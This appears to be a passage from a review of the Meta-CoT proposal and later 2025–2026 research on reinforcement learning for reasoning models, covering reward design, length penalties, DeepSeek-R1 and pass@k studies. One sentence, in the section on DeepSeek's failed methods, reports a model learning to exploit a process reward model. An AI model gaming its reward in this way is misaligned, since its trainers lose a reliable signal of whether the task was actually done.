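Xiang and colleagues say the penalty is not strictly necessary but probably keeps the exploration stable and readable. It also conflicts with one of their hopes, that RL will discover new ways of reasoning, because it discourages every departure from the original search style.

One variant needs no verifier during RL. It replaces r(S, q) with log π_θ(S | Z, q), where S is now a written solution from a dataset. An exploration Z gets a higher reward if it makes the known solution more probable, so the model could train on proofs, which are hard to check automatically. The SFT stage would still need verified answers, and the model would learn to write final solutions only by imitation.

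Xiang and colleagues tested some parts of their proposed training pipeline on a small scale and relied on other groups' results for the rest. They did not run the full pipeline and left its validation to future work.

### Why exploration earns no reward

The argument for rewarding only the final solution comes from meta-RL, which trains a model to explore and adapt to each new problem. On a new problem, a model doesn't know in advance which solutions are correct. Xiang and colleagues cite a result by Ghosh and colleagues (2021) showing that, under such uncertainty, a model trained with standard RL can do arbitrarily worse than one that handles the uncertainty optimally.

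Suppose that exactly one of two methods works on a new problem, with a 60% chance that it is method A, and that the model can tell when a method fails. A model that has learned only to pick the likelier method keeps trying A and succeeds 60% of the time, while one that switches to B when A fails always succeeds. The result shows what can go wrong with standard RL, but not how often it happens in language models.

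One early meta-RL method, RL², gives a model several attempts at each problem and rewards every success. E-RL², which Stadie and colleagues proposed in 2019, rewards only success on the last attempt. For example, a model might have two attempts at a problem. A direct attempt succeeds half the time, but using the first attempt to explore small cases raises the second attempt's chance of success to 90%. Under RL², two direct attempts earn an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and exploring earns 0.9, so the model learns not to explore. Under E-RL², direct attempts earn only 0.5 and exploring still earns 0.9, so the model learns to explore. In the proposed method, the exploration Z corresponds to the unrewarded attempts.

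The main result cited in support comes from programming. In RLEF, a method by Gehring and colleagues (2024), a model writes a program, receives its results on public tests, and revises it. The reward depends only on how the final program does on hidden tests. In the figures Xiang and colleagues reproduce, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 27.5% on the test set before further training, 27.2% after SFT and 40.1% after RL. The 8B model scored 10.5% before further training, 10.0% after SFT and 16.0% after RL.

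This is good evidence for the RL stage but not for starting with search traces, since SFT made almost no difference and the comparison doesn't show whether SFT would have helped the RL that followed. Test results also provide information about what went wrong, which a mathematics problem does not. But when Gehring and colleagues gave the RL-trained models test results from an unrelated problem, the models still improved over several revisions, though they performed worse than with the real results.

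### A discount for length

If longer exploration makes a correct answer more likely, RL may push a model to write more and more. Xiang and colleagues mention that QwQ produced up to 13 solutions to "what is 2+3?" before answering. To counter this, they propose multiplying the reward by γ^|Z|, where |Z| is the length of the exploration and γ is slightly below 1.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9999 per token, for example, an 80% chance of success after 20,000 tokens is worth 0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.11. A 50% chance after 5,000 tokens is worth about 0.30, so the model would learn to give the shorter, less reliable answer. Even certain success after 20,000 tokens would be worth only 0.14. On a hard problem that needs that many tokens, this discount would discourage the exploration that the method is supposed to teach. Xiang and colleagues suggest training with several discounts, each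 tied to an instruction such as "Take as much time as needed", but then the user has to judge the problem's difficulty.

Six of the paper's authors and one new colleague returned to the problem five months later. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, let the model's own success rate set the penalty. The model tries each training problem K times, and each attempt earns

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × max(share of attempts that were correct, 1/K)

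The penalty per token is therefore largest on problems the model already solves reliably. With the paper's β of 10⁻⁷, a 5,000-token answer loses only 0.0005 in reward on a problem that every attempt solves. This small penalty can still affect training, because the RL algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, and when all of them are correct, their rewards differ only because of length.

They applied this to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On 500 MATH problems, average answer length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646 and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The AIME comparison overstates the new model's advantage because the tests cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and the original model probably reached that limit on many of the problems.

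Words that signal backtracking, such as "wait", fell from 34.9 per answer to 13.3, and words that signal checking fell from 7.1 to 2.4. Both fell proportionally more than the length of the answers, which roughly halved. Keyword counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that much of the original model's backtracking and checking was unnecessary on these problems.

Length penalties soon became common. A July 2025 survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, calls them a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. *TRiMS* (2026) describes other methods that train a model to skip written reasoning on simple problems or to stop once it has reasoned enough.

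### From Big MATH to Big-Math

The proposed RL stage needs a large supply of problems with checkable answers. Xiang and colleagues announced a collection called Big MATH, drawn from 1,476,140 existing problems. A base filter left 1,060,362 for SFT. A stricter filter left 733,692 for RL, after removing proofs, multi-part questions, near-duplicates, and any that a model could answer by guessing, such as multiple-choice questions.

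The dataset released in February with *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) has 251,122 problems, about a third as many as the planned RL set. Most of the difference comes from OpenMathInstruct-2, a machine-generated collection that was to supply 496,331 problems but is missing from the release. The release does include 47,010 multiple-choice questions that Albalak and colleagues rewrote to require a worked-out answer.

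To check the answer keys, they also filtered most sources, keeping a problem only if Llama 3.1 8B reached the listed answer at least once in 64 tries, or the much larger Llama 3.1 405B did so in five to eight tries. This removes many problems with wrong answer keys, but also sound problems that neither model could solve, the kind Meta-CoT is supposed to help with. They exempted about 5,500 competition problems from HARP and Omni-MATH, another contest collection.

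## DeepSeek-R1 and later tests of the paper's claims, 2025–2026

Xiang and colleagues thought System 2 reasoning was unlikely to emerge from reinforcement learning (RL) alone in the language models of the time. Two weeks after the Meta-CoT paper appeared, DeepSeek published a result that seemed to fit Lambert's account of o1 much better, in which RL needs no examples of search.

### The case against pure reinforcement learning

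Xiang and colleagues argued that earlier RL had not taught ordinary models to backtrack. The only models that backtracked were o1, QwQ and the preview of DeepSeek-R1, whose makers had not disclosed how they trained them. Xiang and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that standard RL, unlike meta-RL, does not by itself teach a model to explore.

They supported this with results from RLEF, in which a model revises a program after seeing test results. A model allowed only one attempt per problem during training did worse than the original model when both were given many samples. Models trained with three attempts kept improving well beyond three. They also cited an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a model rewarded for both of its attempts at a problem stopped exploring, until the experimenters added a training stage that rewarded only the second attempt.

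But they also conceded that mathematics in plain text is different, because the model can write any text before its answer and read all of it back. They therefore saw "no theoretical reason" why it could not learn to backtrack. This concession weakens much of the theoretical argument. If the reward depends only on the final answer, everything written before it is unrewarded exploration, which the paper's version of meta-RL requires. It remains uncertain whether a model would backtrack often enough for RL to reinforce it.

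### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report later published in *Nature*, describes two models. Of the two, R1-Zero tests the prediction. DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its template required it to write its reasoning and then its answer between marked tags, but didn't specify how to reason. DeepSeek omitted SFT because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

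At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Fixed rules scored them. A mathematics answer had to match the answer key, code had to pass tests, and a separate reward of equal weight checked the format. The RL algorithm, called GRPO, then compared attempts at the same question by computing an "advantage" for each:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

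Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only reinforce things the model already gets right some of the time.

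Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it further to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and its use of "wait" rose sharply at one point in training.

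So a model learned to reason at length without any SFT on search traces. The paper's claim looks wrong as a forecast about the models of the time, unless V3-Base had already learned search behavior from its training text.

### How close DeepSeek came to the proposed method

DeepSeek's training objective is nonetheless very similar to the one Xiang and colleagues proposed. Both reward a correct final answer, do not score the exploration, and penalise drift from a reference model. DeepSeek kept the penalty small and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move far from its starting point in stages, which eases the conflict between the penalty and the aim of finding new ways to reason.

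The full R1 also followed the proposed order, with SFT before RL. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of long reasoning examples, then applied RL, followed by another round of SFT, partly on selected outputs, and more RL. But it used the initial examples to teach R1 a readable, conversational style of reasoning, which was not their purpose in the paper. Although R1-Zero already reasoned well, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek also added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

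The paper's ideas about tree search and process reward models (PRMs) did less well. The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's report lists both as failed attempts. With PRMs, DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step of reasoning and to judge whether an unfinished solution was on track, and the model learned to exploit the PRM. Tree search was difficult because text offers far more possible continuations than chess. Limiting the branches left the search stuck on poor solutions, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide it. One company's failures don't rule these methods out, but R1 shows that a strong reasoning model can be built without them.

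### What base models could already do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's template. The model produced a fair amount of self-reflection before any RL, including remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

This weakens both sides' arguments. R1-Zero is no longer evidence that RL can create backtracking from nothing. But Xiang and colleagues had called the SFT stage critical because backtracking was rare in ordinary training text, and V3-Base's training data evidently contained enough of it.

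Liu and colleagues also found that some apparent effects of RL have more mundane explanations. In their formula for GRPO, the algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of that. Because long wrong answers are penalized less per token, the model learns to write more of them. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related one, a small Qwen model kept its accuracy and wrote much shorter wrong answers. The formula in DeepSeek's revised report does not divide by length, so it is unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero's response length this explains.

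The apparent gain from RL also depends on the prompt. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with no prompt template, but only 7.9% with DeepSeek's. RL could raise the average to around 40% either way, a gain of about 7 points without the template or 32 with it. Most of the larger gain is recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a base model's habits matter, by changing them. Three of the five authors had also worked on the Meta-CoT paper. The team used the same RL to train two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. Both started out weak, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before training, Qwen had checked its work and backtracked far more often than Llama.

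Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained backtracking and other useful habits. After the same RL, Llama did as well as Qwen. Solutions that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. A control that used chains of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so extra tokens alone were not enough here, unlike in the small maze models, which did well even with traces from the wrong maze.

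Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result from ordinary mathematical text. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two large collections, backtracking and checking were infrequent, as Xiang and colleagues had assumed. Gandhi and colleagues selected documents that contained these behaviours and had a larger model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen after RL if it had first been trained further on this text, but not if the text contained little of the behaviour.

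These experiments are the best evidence for putting SFT before RL, at least for small models that rarely backtrack. They also suggest that the SFT stage can be far simpler than the one Xiang and colleagues proposed. If training on solutions with wrong answers works well enough, there is less need for compute-intensive search trees and verified traces. However, the experiments cover only 3-billion-parameter models and one number game, and other tasks may depend on other reasoning habits.

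### New abilities or a more efficient search

Xiang and colleagues considered it clear that RL training makes search more efficient, but saw only weak evidence that it leads to new ways of reasoning. On Countdown problems that none of the hand-written search programs had solved, a model fine-tuned on search traces solved about 1%, and further training raised this to 4% at most. The best result came from STaR, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, so that result is little evidence about RL in the narrower sense. In programming, RLEF's larger model was only about 5% ahead of its starting model at 100 samples, and the gap was narrowing.

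*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without backtracking, which was not possible using traces from o1. Two small models were trained on Countdown, one to backtrack, using full search traces, and the other to answer directly, using only the correct solutions from those traces. The search program that produced the traces had solved 57% of its problems. The models were then tested with equal compute and a perfect checker to identify correct answers. The backtracking model searched in one long output, while the direct model sampled many short ones. The direct model did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku, where solutions take many more steps.

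After RL on Countdown, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of test problems, well above the rate of the program it had learned from, and its searches no longer resembled the program's. The direct model solved about 42% on its first try, but before RL it could already solve all of those problems within 64 samples. Its answers also became much less varied, so extra samples helped it less than before.

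This supports the order Xiang and colleagues proposed, with search traces first and RL second. It also answers a question they had left open, since RL in their Countdown example had only brought the model level with the search programs. But even after RL, the backtracking model did only about as well as the direct model did before RL with many samples, so the simpler method was just as good where a perfect checker is available.

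For larger models, the main challenge came from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the group that made HARP). It compared the pass@k of RL-trained models with that of their base models. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 samples the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the RL-trained model will solve only A.

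Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9% at 128 samples. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model could solve.

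Some of the base models' extra successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the base model had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. But in 2025 Wen and colleagues used a stricter form of pass@k that also requires correct reasoning and, according to *Learning from Less* (2026), found that RL does expand reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues checked too few solutions by hand to settle the disagreement.

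Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples. Evidently, training on long reasoning examples from a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model can solve. This is further evidence for the SFT stage, although these examples came from an RL-trained model rather than a search program.

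### Longer training and controlled tests

One reply was that RL needs to run for longer. *ProRL*, a paper from May 2025, argued that prolonged RL can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 RL-trained models, including ProRL v2, with their starting models. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries.

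When ProRL v2 was tested on physics problems at the limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing more answers within that limit. Across all 20 models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved, and 3.5% held up after more sampling or a close reading. However, the starting models had all already learned to reason at length, and 18 of the 20 had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the results are weaker evidence about RL on a true base model or a much larger one.

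In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. A small model learned to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more than the 256 tokens available. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 samples per problem.

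After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 samples. It had learned valid shortcuts absent from its training data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, the "guess and check" method on Rush and Ritter's list, improved performance faster at first but then stalled. The fine-tuned model copied any invalid steps in those solutions, whereas the model trained with RL also learned from failed attempts and made such steps less often. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

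This is good evidence that RL can combine familiar steps into a new method. How new the ability is depends partly on the token limit, because the limit made the harder problems so hard for the base model. Yang would attribute some gains of this kind to finishing within the limit. A shorter method is still an advance if the longer one doesn't fit, and mathematicians make many of their advances by finding shorter methods.

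In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where in an answer RL makes a difference. They had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 AIME problems and, at each step, compared its preferred next token with that of its RL-trained version. The two tokens differed at about 4% of steps. The table shows how often the first answer was correct under different ways of mixing the models.

| How the answer was written | Correct |
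|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own top choice at disagreements, after the same opening | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the RL-trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model alone | 19.3% |

Borrowing a few tokens recovered about 90% of the gain, so the base model could do most of the reasoning when steered at the right moments. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not have the same effect. That fits the prompting experiment by Xiang and colleagues, in which models admitted more mistakes without consistently getting more answers right. The mixed model also solved 67.5% of problems within 256 samples, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model, which supports the finding that RL reduces variety.

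All of these controlled tests use models far weaker than the best of 2026. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz described an OpenAI model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, mostly from a single prompt. Systems trained to reason can therefore produce mathematics that nobody had written down, but this does not show what RL contributed. OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders could not test its base model on the same problems with the same number of tries. A better base model, more RL, longer reasoning and search at answer time could each explain part of the success.

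### From learning to reason to learning to learn

Most of this research started from DeepSeek-R1 rather than the Meta-CoT paper. Liu and colleagues set out to explain R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues tested the kind of RL that R1 had made popular. Gandhi and colleagues cite the Meta-CoT paper, but only in passing, alongside work on board games. The paper most clearly influenced its own authors' later work, including their study of length penalties.

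Rafael Rafailov, who co-wrote the Meta-CoT paper and had since joined the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, took the idea further in a talk at the TED AI conference in October 2025. He complained that a coding assistant starts from scratch every day, whatever it worked out the day before, because its training rewards it for solving the task at hand and not for learning from it. He proposed giving a model a whole textbook instead of separate problems. The model would work through the chapters and exercises in order and earn its reward for how much it improved along the way. What it learns from each problem should then help with the next, whereas the model in the Meta-CoT paper explores only to solve the problem it has been given.
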